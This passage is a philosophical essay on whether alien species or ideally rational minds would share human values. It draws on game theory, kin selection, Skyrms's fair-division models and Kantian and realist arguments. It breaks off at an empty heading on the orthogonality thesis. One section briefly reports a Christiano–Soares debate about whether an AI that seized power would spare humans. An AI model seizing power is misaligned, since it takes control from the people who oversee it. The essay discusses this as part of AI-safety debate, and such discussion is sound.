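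This calculation applies to any creatures that meet often, can tell each other apart, remember who cheated and face payoffs of this kind, even if their bodies and brains are nothing like ours. It would be hard to find a better candidate for a pressure that every social species shares. Although repetition makes cooperation possible, it doesn't guarantee it. In the same model, a population can go on cheating for ever, because a lone cooperator among cheats gets 0 in the first round and no more than 1 in any later one.

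The model also does not specify motives. Humans keep their promises to partners partly because they like them and feel guilty when they let them down. Our ancestors could not have calculated the expected value of every favour, but these feelings guided them well enough. A species with better memory and arithmetic might keep its promises just as reliably without feeling affection or guilt.

### Kinship

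The biologist W. D. Hamilton found in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is what the helper loses in reproduction, *b* is what the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For human full siblings, *r* is 0.5. A gene that leads someone to have one fewer child in order to help a sibling will therefore spread only if the help gives the sibling more than two extra children.

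Female bees grow from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones, so a male has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. If the queen has mated once, her daughters have a relatedness of 0.75 to each other and 0.25 to their brothers. A worker who gives up one offspring therefore breaks even genetically if a sister gains 1.33 offspring or a brother gains 4.

Honeybee queens, however, mate with many males. With *n* equally successful fathers, the average relatedness between sisters is 1/4 + 1/(2*n*), which for ten fathers is only 0.3. Honeybee workers are therefore less closely related to each other than human sisters are, yet they hardly ever breed. Part of the reason is coercion. With ten fathers, a worker is related by 0.25 to the queen's sons but by only 0.15, on average, to other workers' sons, so destroying other workers' eggs helps spread her genes. Francis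 Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed in 1989 that honeybee workers do eat each other's eggs, so a worker gains little by laying.

Hamilton's rule should hold wherever heredity works by copying genes, but how much helping it favours depends on how a species reproduces and whether its members can recognise relatives. In a species that reproduces by cloning, the relatedness *r* between clones is 1, so selection favours any sacrifice that adds more to another clone's reproduction than it takes from the individual's own. In a species that scatters its eggs in the sea and cannot recognise its relatives, the rule favours almost no helping. If intelligent species evolved from both, the first might find it natural to die for a sibling, while the second might have no concept of siblings.

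### Equal shares

Equal division seems to be a value that many species could develop independently. The philosopher Brian Skyrms tested the idea in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) with a game in which two individuals find a cake that neither has a special claim to, and each demands a share. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

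A population in which everyone demands half the cake is stable, because a newcomer who demands two thirds gets nothing and one who demands a third gets only a third. But a population split evenly between modest individuals, who demand a third, and greedy ones, who demand two thirds, is stable too. The modest always get a third. The greedy get two thirds when they meet someone modest, which happens half the time, so they also average a third. A newcomer who demands half gets it only from the modest and averages a quarter. No one can do better by changing their demand, even though the whole cake is wasted whenever two greedy individuals meet.

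Skyrms simulated populations whose members demanded shares of a ten-slice cake. Each population started with a random mixture of demands, and the more successful demands spread. Equal division took over in about 62 per cent of runs. Most of the others ended in a mixture of greedy and modest demands, such as six slices and four.

The result changes if individuals tend to meet their own type. Suppose a fraction *e* of each individual's meetings are with its own type and the rest are random. In the stable mixture of greedy and modest, each type still averages a third, but a fair divider, who demands half, now averages 1/4 + *e*/2 as a newcomer. This is more than a third when *e* exceeds one sixth, so fair dividers can then invade. Skyrms also found that a fairly small tendency to meet one's own type was enough to eliminate the unequal outcomes.

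Justin D'Arms, Robert Batterman and Krzysztof Górny objected in 1998 that he had no good reason to assume this tendency. Greedy individuals do best when they meet modest ones, so they should seek out modest ones, and that would help the unequal mixture survive. The figure of 62 per cent also depends on which demands the model allows and on treating every starting mixture as equally likely. Nobody knows which mixture a real species would start with.

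Another difficulty is that real individuals can tell each other apart. If tall individuals demand two thirds from short ones, and short ones demand a third from tall ones, neither side gains by changing, and no cake is wasted. Cailin O'Connor's *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) examines how such unequal conventions can arise from differences that have nothing to do with merit. A species with two sexes, several castes or large differences in size would have plenty of traits on which to base them. Skyrms's model therefore gives some reason to expect equal sharing among individuals who are alike in the relevant ways, but it does not predict which differences a species will treat as relevant. The model also explains a habit of demanding half, which a creature can have without thinking that equality is good.

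### Sixty societies, one species

Human societies seem to value cooperation almost everywhere. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They used the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation to predict seven kinds of behaviour that people would consider good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting prior possession. They then searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies from around the world for passages showing how people judged these behaviours.

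In 961 of the 962 such judgements, the behaviour counted as good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he was not afraid of the owner. Even there, the admiration was for bravery, another item on the list.

This is strong evidence that humans everywhere approve of cooperation, but the study's design could not show that morality consists only of cooperation. The researchers looked up how people judged seven behaviours chosen from the theory, rather than collecting everything people consider right or wrong and counting how much of it concerned cooperation. Rules about food, sex and the dead might have fitted the theory less well.

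The larger problem for predicting other species' values is that all 60 societies are human. Their members have common ancestors, long childhoods and much the same emotions. A biologist who took 60 samples from the flask where Lenski's *E. coli* evolved to eat citrate might conclude that all *E. coli* eat it. To find out how far the result depends on being human, we would need societies that evolved separately, and we know of none whose morality we could read about.

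### The octopus

Octopuses are evidence that considerable intelligence can evolve without much of a society. They are the closest we have to a case of intelligence evolving separately from ours, since their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. They learn quickly, solve puzzles and escape from tanks, yet most live alone. Many live only a year or two, mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, and the young never meet a parent. Adults of many species eat smaller octopuses when they can.

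Octopuses are sometimes social. At a site in Jervis Bay, Australia, they live close together and signal to one another, and other octopus species hunt alongside reef fish. Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues filmed octopuses punching fish during these hunts, in some cases perhaps to punish them or control their behaviour.

Octopuses have no technology and, because each generation starts afresh, little chance of acquiring any. Their descendants would probably have to live longer and learn from one another before they built anything complicated, and by then they would be more social. But they could learn from others without feeling affection for them. An octopus could watch its neighbour from its den, copy what it did and later trade with it. A civilisation that grew out of such habits might have strict rules about dens and debts but little tenderness towards the young or the sick. This is speculation,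 but it suggests that honest dealing and tenderness, which go together in humans, could each evolve without the other. Repeated exchange creates the pressure to deal honestly, while tenderness probably owes more to parental care.

### Creatures who cannot retaliate

Reciprocity explains why individuals restrain themselves towards those who can hurt or help them. David Hume saw its limit in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thought compassion would require us to give them "gentle usage", but we would owe them no justice, and they could have no rights or property.

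The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives the same result. The stronger side will cooperate only if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − *P*), where *P* is its payoff in each round after the other side retaliates. Between equals, *P* is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If retaliation is so weak that the stronger side still gets 2.5, the threshold rises to 0.8. At 2.9 it is about 0.95, and at 3 or more the stronger side won't cooperate, however likely another round is.

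A strong species might also treat a weak one well to protect its reputation with other strong species, but only if they care about the weak or take cruelty as a sign of how they would be treated themselves. Or it may worry that the weak species will one day be strong. Neither reason applies when the weak species will never have power and nobody else is watching.

Hume relied on humanity, or sympathy, to protect his weaker creatures, but he knew that people with power often lack it. He remarked that the great superiority of Europeans over American Indians had tempted the Europeans to imagine them to be such creatures, and to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. If concern for the powerless is to evolve, it needs some other source, such as parental feeling that extends to other helpless creatures. Humans have such feelings, but the models give no reason to think that every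 species does.

Cooperation within a group can even lead it to treat outsiders or its own weaker members worse. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise cooperation "or anything else" in large groups. Suppose each member loses 3 units of welfare by following a rule, but the others punish anyone who breaks it with a loss of 5. Everyone is then better off obeying, whatever the rule requires. If members also punish those who fail to punish, the rule can last even when it benefits nobody.

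Honeybees cooperate in this sense when they destroy eggs, and so do Yudkowsky's Babyeaters when they eat children. Slaveholders in the American South paid their debts to one another, admired courage and generosity, and helped catch one another's runaways. They could have approved of all seven of Curry's behaviours and still kept their slaves. An observer who knew only that a species was highly cooperative could not infer how its members would treat someone who had no say in their decisions.

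### Whether evolved aliens would be kind

Social evolution may often produce concern for the powerless, even if it does not guarantee it. AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares disagreed about this in an online exchange. They mainly argued about whether an AI that seized power would spare humans, but they also discussed evolved minds.

Christiano was interested in very small amounts of kindness, measured by the share of resources a species would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humans would spend well over a millionth. Selection against so little kindness is negligible, so it could easily survive. A creature with a messy collection of desires also has many chances for one of them to be kind. He said he had no idea under what conditions evolved life would be kind, but saw no reason to assume that humans are unusual.

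Yudkowsky listed about ten peculiarities of our history that contributed to human kindness. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, for example, and used empathy to predict one another. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky inferred that few other species would have followed the same route, and gave aliens perhaps a 5 per cent chance of being nice. Christiano thought the list supported the opposite conclusion. If ten factors each add some kindness, other species will probably have their own mix of such factors, and kindness should vary less between species than if it depended on one rare accident.

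This is a good reply, but it assumes that each factor contributes to kindness on its own. If the factors work only in combination, each further requirement makes kindness rarer. For instance, sympathy may do nothing for strangers unless a species also has some reason to deal with them. Christiano thought that in humans the factors seemed closer to additive, but neither side had evidence from a second species.

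He also denied that humans single out kindness merely because they happen to have it. Any species could wonder whether a stronger one would spare it, whereas asking whether aliens would like ice cream reflects the asker's own peculiar tastes. The human case is therefore some evidence that kindness is common, although a callous species reasoning from its own case would conclude that callousness is common.

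Soares doubted that humans are kind even in Christiano's sense. There are many ways to satisfy a weaker creature's preferences, such as granting its wishes, including those that would ruin it, or helping it become what it would want to be after long reflection. Soares guessed that if humans met a young alien species, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than grant its wishes or leave it alone. He thought other minds would probably settle on a different way of caring, and that the weaker species might not survive it or recognise itself afterwards.

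Christiano replied that ordinary kind people ask those they are helping, and stop if they object. We can see that a creature does not want to die without working out its ideal wishes. Soares answered that creatures without consistent preferences might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Christiano seems right that avoiding murder takes much less understanding than doing someone good. Other participants raised a harder problem for him, which is that other motives easily outweigh a small amount of kindness. Humans, for example, spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them.

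In an earlier essay, Soares traced humans' wide concern for others to three conditions: people's success depended on more than their relatives, nobody could calculate the exact advantage of each act, and selection had too little time to narrow the concern again. He was unsure how often these conditions occur together. His best guess was that many alien species would trade with us grudgingly but kill us if we were weaker, and that fewer would be friendly.

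He also estimated how good the future would be if a randomly chosen evolved species shaped it according to the values that species would hold on reflection. He expected it to be much better than an empty universe, with cruel outcomes fairly rare, but orders of magnitude worse than what humans would achieve even without superintelligent help. He gave humans without such help about an 80% chance of reaching at least a "weak utopia", provided that nobody conquered them. Part of his doubt about aliens was whether they would be conscious. He thought it two or three times as likely that few advanced species are conscious as that many are, but gave about a 25% chance that his view of the matter contained a huge mistake. He called his numbers rough and unstable.

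Soares acknowledges that the ranking uses human values. He wants a future with many kinds of minds, but regards this as a human wish that other species may not share. An alien who made the same estimate by its own values might well rank its own species first.

### Selection among civilisations

Even if many species start out callous, the ones that last might not be. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that cooperation is adaptive for whole societies as well as for individuals, and becomes more adaptive as societies grow richer. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens even though the universe has had so much time to produce them.

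The argument starts with two foragers whose luck varies. If one has a large catch and the other has none, the first loses little by sharing and may save the second, who can return the favour later. Vallstrom cites evidence that wellbeing rises roughly with the logarithm of income. On that scale, if someone with 10 units of income gives 4 to someone with 1, the giver's wellbeing falls by about 0.5 and the recipient's rises by about 1.6. People in richer societies should therefore lose less wellbeing by being generous. They should also see little point in conquering a galaxy, since each further star would add little to their wellbeing, which could explain why no other species has visited Earth.

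As evidence, Vallstrom points to falling violence and prejudice among humans as they became wealthier. But in some experiments he cites, where one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money, the share given away falls as the sum grows. The argument also depends on what a species wants. A species that wants comfort may soon have enough, but one that wants as many descendants or as much music as possible gains as much from its billionth star as from its first. If even a few species have such goals, they will take the stars that the others leave.

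A related argument is that warlike species destroy themselves before they reach other stars. That might remove species whose members cannot live with one another, but it would leave species that are peaceful among themselves and ruthless toward outsiders, as a colony of clones might be.

Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that selection among civilisations may favour the inconspicuous. Inhabited planets are far apart and hard to find unless their inhabitants advertise themselves, and a living planet would be valuable to other species. If species that attract attention tend to fall victim to others, the survivors will mostly be hard to detect. Some may hide on purpose, and others may have no interest in exploring.

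He considers the objection that any species able to travel between stars would have learned to cooperate and to respect other cultures. He hopes this is true, but thinks the last few thousand years on Earth give reason to doubt it. Everything alive has presumably evolved to compete for resources, and a species that controls many of them has probably kept a strong urge to live and multiply. Even a cautious species with no wish to conquer might destroy a noisy neighbour for fear that it would attract predators to the area.

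The repeated prisoner's dilemma supports some of this pessimism. Suppose two civilisations can respond to each other only once a century, and every year there is a 1 per cent chance that their dealings end for good. The chance of another round is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, which is too low for the threat of permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation. If they could respond every fifty years, the chance would be about 0.61, which is high enough. If one side can destroy the other in a single attack, the victim cannot retaliate at all.

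Kent admits that his hypothesis may be wrong and that an attacker's risk of revealing itself complicates it. If a planet suddenly falls silent, distant observers could infer that something dangerous may be nearby. Fear of being seen could then deter attacks on conspicuous species. He concludes only that selection may have made such species much rarer.

Both arguments also depend on there being enough encounters for selection to work on. Lenski's bacteria go through several generations a day, whereas civilisations may meet once in millions of years, if ever. It is also unclear how far a civilisation's colonies would inherit its values. If Kent is right that survivors mostly hide, meetings would be even rarer, and selection would act mainly on how visible a species is. Whether it was gentle or cruel at home would then make little difference to its survival.

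## Whether reasoning alone would lead different minds to the same values

Evolution may give two intelligent species different values, but some philosophers think reasoning alone would lead them to the same morality. They often compare morality with mathematics. Species with different numbers of fingers might count in different ways, but all of them would find that 17 is prime. If reasoning settles moral questions in the same way, a species' history affects only how long it takes to find the answers.

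A single imaginary species can help test all the arguments for this view. Suppose its members live in colonies. Each worker can think, talk and feel pain, and would mildly prefer to go on living. The species is strictly impartial, but between colonies rather than between individuals. When a flood threatens one colony of 50,000 workers and another of 2,000, and rescuers can reach only one, they toss a coin. When a colony can become slightly safer by working a hundred members to death, it does so, and nobody thinks the deaths matter except as lost labour. Most humans would think both decisions wrong. Could they give the species a reason that would make it irrational to disagree?

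### Hume on reason and desire

Hume's view suggests that reasoning alone might not lead different minds to the same values. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that we use reason to learn what is true and what follows from what, but that it moves us to act only by serving desires we already have. Reasoning can correct a desire that rests on a mistake. Someone who wants a fruit because they think it is sweet may stop wanting it when they learn that it is bitter. But Hume thought a desire that rests on no mistake can't be unreasonable, even if someone would rather see the world destroyed than have their finger scratched.

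The hive species knows that workers feel pain but doesn't think this matters. If it believed that they felt no pain, humans could correct it. Instead, humans would have to appeal to something else the workers cared about. Hume expected humans to agree on many things because they share a capacity for sympathy, but he gave no reason to expect the same sympathy in every thinking creature.

### Kant and Korsgaard

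Kant thought that any being that chooses how to act is already committed to morality, whatever it happens to want. In outline, he argued:

1. A rational being acts on principles, such as "I will lie when it pays", and not only on impulse.
2. If it is free, nothing outside its will can give it these principles, and Kant counts desires as outside the will. Followers of Hume object that a being with no desires to serve would have no reason to prefer one principle to another.
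3. All that can guide its choice is the idea of a law, which holds for everyone, so it must act only on principles that it could will everyone to follow. But an egoist can reply that "promote your own interests" is also a law, and that she is happy for everyone to follow it.
4. Immoral principles fail this test. If everyone lied when it paid, nobody would believe anyone, and lying would stop paying. But some principles that most humans consider immoral seem to pass.

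The hive workers' principle seems to pass. A worker can consistently will that every colony use up its members whenever it gains by doing so, even though she may be next. Kant's Formula of Humanity is harder for her to satisfy. As *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* quotes it, we must treat humanity, in ourselves and others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Kantians use "humanity" for the capacity to choose one's own ends, so the workers have it too. A colony that works them to death seems to treat them merely as means.

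Korsgaard accepts that egoists act on a law, and therefore thinks she needs a further argument to show that everyone must value humanity. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, sets out one version of it:

1. You cannot act unless you take some impulse to be a reason to act.
2. You cannot do that unless the impulse fits some way in which you identify yourself, for instance as a parent or a citizen.
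3. You cannot identify yourself in any such way unless you also identify yourself as human, meaning a being who needs reasons in order to act.
4. You cannot do that without valuing your own humanity. The philosopher John Skorupski objects that there might be valuable things to do even if humanity were worthless. A hive worker might think that the colony matters and that her ability to choose is only a tool for serving it.
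5. So you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all.

Stern thinks that a revised version of this argument works if we grant its assumptions, including Korsgaard's antirealism about value. But the argument shows at most that a worker must value her own humanity, and Korsgaard still has to show that the worker must value other workers' humanity too. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no language that only one person could understand. She thinks reasons must be public in a similar way, so nobody can have reasons that count only for them. Skorupski replies that an egoist's reasons are not private in Wittgenstein's sense. I can understand why your toothache gives you a reason to see a dentist without thinking that it gives me a reason to pay for your visit.

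In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch raised a more general objection, which applies even if acting does require valuing humanity. He imagines a "shmagent", who does something very like acting but without this commitment, and who asks why it should care about being an agent. Someone who moves chess pieces without trying to win may not be playing chess, but this is a criticism only if they had a reason to play chess. Korsgaard's defenders answer that nobody can opt out of agency as they can out of chess, since even asking for a reason is something an agent does. Enoch replies that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to play it well. He seems right that the defenders need to show more than that agency is inescapable. A hive worker who learned that she didn't fully count as an agent might see no reason to become one, since her colony had never needed her to be.

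It is also unclear whether the agents in this species are the workers or the colonies. If workers debate and vote, then all carry out the decision without questioning it, the colony may fit Korsgaard's description of a reflective agent better than any worker does. Her argument would then lead colonies to value colonies, which they already do. Samuel (2023) argues in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* that Kantian constructivists cannot derive definite norms from agency, and that their individualistic picture of agency cannot explain why morality is social. Samuel proposes a social conception of agency to deal with the second problem. This may not be enough, since members of the hive species are thoroughly social and still have no qualms about using one another up.

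### Gewirth's argument from agency to rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from fewer assumptions, starting from the fact that agents want things.

1. When I act for a purpose, I regard that purpose as good, if only in the sense that I want to achieve it.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need some freedom and wellbeing to pursue them, so I must regard these as necessary goods. Even someone who intends to kill themselves has to be alive and free to do it.
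3. I must therefore claim a right to freedom and wellbeing, which means thinking that others ought not to take them from me. Bernard Williams objected that I can need something, and resist anyone who tries to take it, without thinking that they have any duty to leave it alone. A chess player doesn't think that her opponent ought to spare her queen.
4. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must accept that they have the same right.

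Gewirth thought that any agent who denied the conclusion would contradict itself. If the third step worked, the fourth would be hard to reject. But an egoist can avoid contradiction by guarding what she needs without making any claim about what others ought to do.

A hive worker may fail to make the claim for a different reason. Her main purpose is for her colony to flourish, and she needs to live only as long as her life helps it. When the colony would gain more from her death, she serves her own purpose by dying. Gewirth could answer that she still needs the freedom to decide this for herself, and that some of the hundred workers would mildly prefer to live. If we granted him the third step, colonies could ask for volunteers but not force anyone. This would change hive morality a lot but still leave it very different from ours.

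### An ideally coherent Caligula

Street thinks all such arguments fail, because the bare fact that a being values something doesn't imply that it should value anything in particular. Her test case, borrowed from Allan Gibbard, is a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. Kantians have to find a mistake in his thinking. He needs his own freedom to carry out his plans, but he can value it for that purpose alone, without having to think that his victims ought to respect it.

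She also asks what Kantians mean by saying that an agent must value humanity. If they mean that everyone has a reason to value it whatever their attitudes, their view becomes a form of realism, which Kantian constructivists want to avoid. If they mean only that a being who doesn't value humanity isn't an agent, their claim is like saying that a parent must have children, which is true but gives childless people no reason to have any.

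Kantians can answer that there is another kind of "must", since Street agrees that anyone who has an end has a reason to take the means it requires. If some means are necessary for every end, as staying alive long enough to act seems to be, then every agent has a reason to take them. This is a good answer to Street's claim that agency cannot give rise to universal reasons. But it doesn't give Caligula a reason to spare his victims, since the means he needs are his own life and freedom, not theirs.

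Many philosophers reject Humean constructivism because it implies that Caligula could have a reason to torture people, which they find absurd. Street accepts this conclusion but tries to make it less shocking. She thinks no human has ever been like this imagined Caligula, who would be so strange that our reactions to real tyrants are a poor guide to him. Saying that he has a reason to torture people also does not mean endorsing it. The rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him, because we care about his victims.

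Parfit used a milder case to argue that some preferences are irrational even if they involve no mistake about facts. A man cares normally about his future pleasures and pains, except those on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on Wednesday. Street replied that the details of the story matter. If the man minds the pain as usual when Tuesday comes, then, as *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarises her point, his earlier selves are at war with his Tuesday self and plot to make it suffer. This makes him look less like one person with an odd preference and more like several people with conflicting interests, so the example is less clearly a case of irrationality. Rationalists need an example of a preference that is plainly irrational even though the being that has it is perfectly coherent and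 well informed.

### Sidgwick's axioms

Sidgwick's comparison of moral axioms with geometry suggests an argument that applies to any mind able to think clearly about them:

1. Some moral principles are self-evident. One ought to aim at one's own good, any individual's good matters as much as any other's "from the point of view of the universe", and general rules apply impartially. Lillehammer objects that these are too indeterminate to guide anyone until we add an account of what is good, and no such account is self-evident. Sidgwick himself warned against "sham axioms", which are certain only because they say so little.
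2. The axioms together tell us what to do. Lillehammer's second objection is that they are inconsistent in practice, since my own good and the general good often conflict.
3. Because the axioms are self-evident, they hold for any rational being, whatever its history. Lillehammer's third objection is that the concepts in them may themselves be contingent.

Humans who accept the axioms already disagree about how to apply them. Sidgwick added that the only good is happiness, while Darwin preferred to measure the general good by how many individuals were healthy, vigorous and in full possession of their faculties. A review of *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books gives the example of a widow whose husband had been leading a secret life. A kind lie may spare her misery, but it wrongs her if she wants to know the truth. The axioms also leave open the more basic question of what counts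 as an individual. The hive species agrees that any individual's good matters as much as any other's, but takes "individual" to mean a colony.

Sidgwick ended *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) without resolving the conflict between one's own good and the general good. Unless an afterlife makes up for sacrifices, he thought, reason supports both sides, and non-rational impulses have to decide. Evolution is likely to make these impulses differ between species, so a human may well choose to survive where a hive worker would hardly hesitate to die for her colony.

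Lillehammer's worry about contingency depends partly on what Sidgwick meant. The historian J. B. Schneewind reads Sidgwick's axioms as what reason requires of action under the basic conditions of human life. On that reading, Sidgwick could be right about humans even if creatures living under other conditions had different axioms. If he meant that the axioms hold for every possible mind, he would have to show that the ideas in them, such as the idea of one's own good, are not products of our way of life.

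### Singer's expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer describes how reasoning could lead a species towards Sidgwick's second axiom. Members of a group have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they start to give reasons that treat each member's interests alike. Once they accept that one member matters no more than another, they have to ask, to be consistent, why their group should matter more than other groups. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on may go further than they intended. Reason evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce, but Singer thinks it lets us follow objective standards of argument even when this doesn't help our genes.

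The hive species has already reasoned impartially as far as it can, but about colonies rather than individuals. Its members asked why their own colony should matter more than others and found no answer. Singer could ask them why a worker's pain should matter less than a colony's decline. The workers could reply that humans don't count each organ of the body separately either. Singer would say that workers feel and kidneys don't. That difference is relevant if feelings are what matter, but this is what he and the workers disagree about, and consistency alone doesn't settle it.

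Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer proposed a test for settling such disputes in "The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason" (2012). They think we should trust a moral intuition if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree, and if we cannot explain it as the product of evolution or some other process unrelated to truth. They argue that natural selection explains why we favour ourselves and our relatives, but not why anyone would think a stranger's good matters as much as their own. They conclude that the axiom of benevolence passes the test and egoism does not, which resolves Sidgwick's conflict between the two.

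Humans could use this test to challenge the hive species' belief that only colonies count. Selection acting on whole colonies would easily explain why workers think this, so they should trust the belief less. But selection could also explain why humans, who mostly reproduce as individuals, find it obvious that individuals count. In the hive species, it would even explain any impartial concern workers had for one another, so the same principle could pass the test on one planet and fail it on another. The philosopher Guy Kahane has pointed out a related difficulty. We can't apply impartial benevolence until we know what is good for someone, and evolution explains very well why we think pain is bad for us. If we discard every intuition that evolution can explain, we may have no beliefs left about what is good for anyone.

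### Smith's fully rational agents

Michael Smith's argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994) relies on desires that everyone would have if they reasoned perfectly.

1. If it is right to do something in certain circumstances, anyone in those circumstances has a reason to do it. Noordhof (1999), in *Moral requirements are still not rational requirements*, traces this to Smith's truism that we expect people to do what morality requires. But "expect" may only mean "demand" here, as when a teacher expects homework from a pupil who never does any.
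2. There are such reasons only if all fully rational agents would come to want the same things. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, objects that this makes far too much depend on agreement. If even one coherent eccentric disagreed, nobody would have any reason to avoid pain.
3. Fully rational agents know all the relevant facts, have no false beliefs and have made their desires coherent. Moral argument has tended to bring people to agree, which suggests that such agents would all agree. Sobel replies that much of this agreement came from shared upbringing, religious authority, bad logic and the weakness of those who might have objected.

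Smith doesn't require everyone to have the same tastes. If you like wine and I like beer, we can agree that anyone who likes wine has a reason to go to the wine bar. But Sobel points out that this kind of agreement doesn't work for ideals. In an example of Gibbard's, someone who dislikes spinach is willing to eat it if they come to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty doesn't want to be cruel even if they come to enjoy it. Rational agents would therefore have to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes, and also share all their ideals, including personal ones that have nothing to do with morality, such as some people's desire to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion.

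Sobel, like Hassan, would count historical agreement as evidence for Smith's view only if sound arguments produced it, but he adds that the cultures involved must have been very different. Even a series of such cases would be a small sample, because Smith's claim covers every possible rational agent. Killing everyone who disagreed would produce agreement but wouldn't make the survivors right. Because the claim covers possible agents, it doesn't matter that the hive species is imaginary. If its members could be fully rational and still count only colonies, Smith's claim is false.

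Smith has since given up the argument. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modelled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds good grounds, by their own standards, to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon thinks that morality consists of principles people can justify to one another. To say which of them reasons badly, we would have to know which premises deserve belief, and it would be circular to settle that by appealing to what ideal reasoners would agree on. The hive species could also produce an equally careful philosopher.

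Smith now defends a narrower kind of agreement. He thinks that agents, like parasites, are a kind of thing with its own standard of success. A good parasite lives well off its host, and a good agent reliably does what it has most reason to do. An agent who cares only about its own projects has fragile success, because it depends on others happening to want compatible things, being weak enough to dominate, or being too far away to interfere. Agents would succeed more reliably if they all wanted everyone to be able to learn and achieve their aims, and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities. Smith concludes that every ideal agent has these two desires, and that the desires also give reasons to all other agents.

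This is the most direct support for the hundred workers in any of these arguments, since a colony that works them to death destroys their ability to achieve anything. But the prisoner's dilemma shows that even when all agents would do better if everyone were helpful, it isn't obvious that each has a reason to be helpful. Smith can say that the standard applies to agents as such, but then Enoch's shmagent can ask why it should care about meeting that standard. Smith also defines agents very widely, including kangaroos, sharks and perhaps some insects, because beliefs and desires help to explain their behaviour. A colony might qualify too. Smith leaves ideal agents to balance the two desires when they conflict, and it is unclear how they would balance the colony's aims against those of its workers.

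### Parfit's convergence claim

Parfit was a realist, and thought that a great deal was at stake in whether moral truths exist. *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a collection of replies to him, describes his view that if there were no objective truths about what we have reason to do, nothing would matter. Persistent disagreement among careful thinkers would be evidence that we have no way of knowing such truths. In *On What Matters* (2011), he tried to meet this worry roughly as follows:

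1. We can recognise some truths about reasons just by thinking about them. For example, the fact that something would be agony is a reason to want to avoid it. Street would say that this depends on our minding agony, as all of us do.
2. If we have this ability, people would come to have similar beliefs about reasons in ideal conditions, where everyone knew the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, understood and reflected on the arguments, and was free from distorting influences. The trouble is deciding what counts as distorting. If we counted any influence that led people to disagree with us, the claim would be true by definition.
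3. We have grounds to expect this agreement. Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival theories, including Kant's and utilitarianism, support the same principles, as if their defenders had been climbing one mountain from different sides. But all the climbers were human, and many philosophers deny that they were on the same mountain.

In 1984 Parfit wrote that ethics without religion was at a very early stage, and that nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree about it as they have about mathematics. Sobel accepts that this leaves room for hope, but notes that it also weakens the case from history. If religion held back moral reasoning until recently, moral agreement in the religious past is weak evidence of where reasoning leads.

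The hive workers could accept Parfit's example, each agreeing that her own agony gives her a reason to want it to stop but denying that it gives the colony a reason to do anything. Parfit would have to show that some distorting influence explains their denial. The blog post *Moral Lottery* (2011) suggests that realists should judge whether an alien species is morally reliable by its actual judgements. On this test, aliens who are sympathetic and want other sentient beings to do well are probably reliable. This test is a sensible way to decide whom to trust if our own values are roughly right, but it cannot show that reasoning leads different species to the same values, because it treats agreement with us as the sign of good reasoning.

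### Williams on science and ethics

Williams thought that even if humans and the hive species came to agree, we would have to ask why. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he argued that science can aim at what he called an absolute conception of the world, a description that depends as little as possible on the peculiarities of those who give it. An alien scientist might have no idea what humans mean by "green" but could still measure the wavelength of the light from a leaf. The absolute conception could also explain why the alien and the human each see the leaf as they do. So if two species agreed about the electron's mass, he thought the explanation could be that the electron has that mass.

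Williams thought that nothing similar was available in ethics. People can know that an act was cowardly or cruel, but only because they share a way of life in which those concepts guide what they do. Outsiders can learn to follow such a concept without wanting to use it. A society's needs, upbringing and institutions would explain why its members agree, without any need for moral facts that their judgements had tracked. He considered it conceivable, though unlikely, that facts about human nature would show one kind of ethical life to be best for humans. This would give humans a common answer, but it wouldn't apply to the hive species.

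Rationalists can reply that mathematics doesn't fit Williams's picture of science either. Numbers don't cause anyone to believe that 17 is prime, but humans and aliens would agree that it is because each could check that no whole number between 1 and 17 divides it. So convergence in ethics could also be evidence of truth if equally compelling arguments produced it. That reply seems right, but it makes the case for moral convergence depend on having such arguments. Each of the arguments above has at least one step that persuades only those who already accept something that a coherent egoist, a Caligula or a hive worker can reject.

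### The orthogonality thesis

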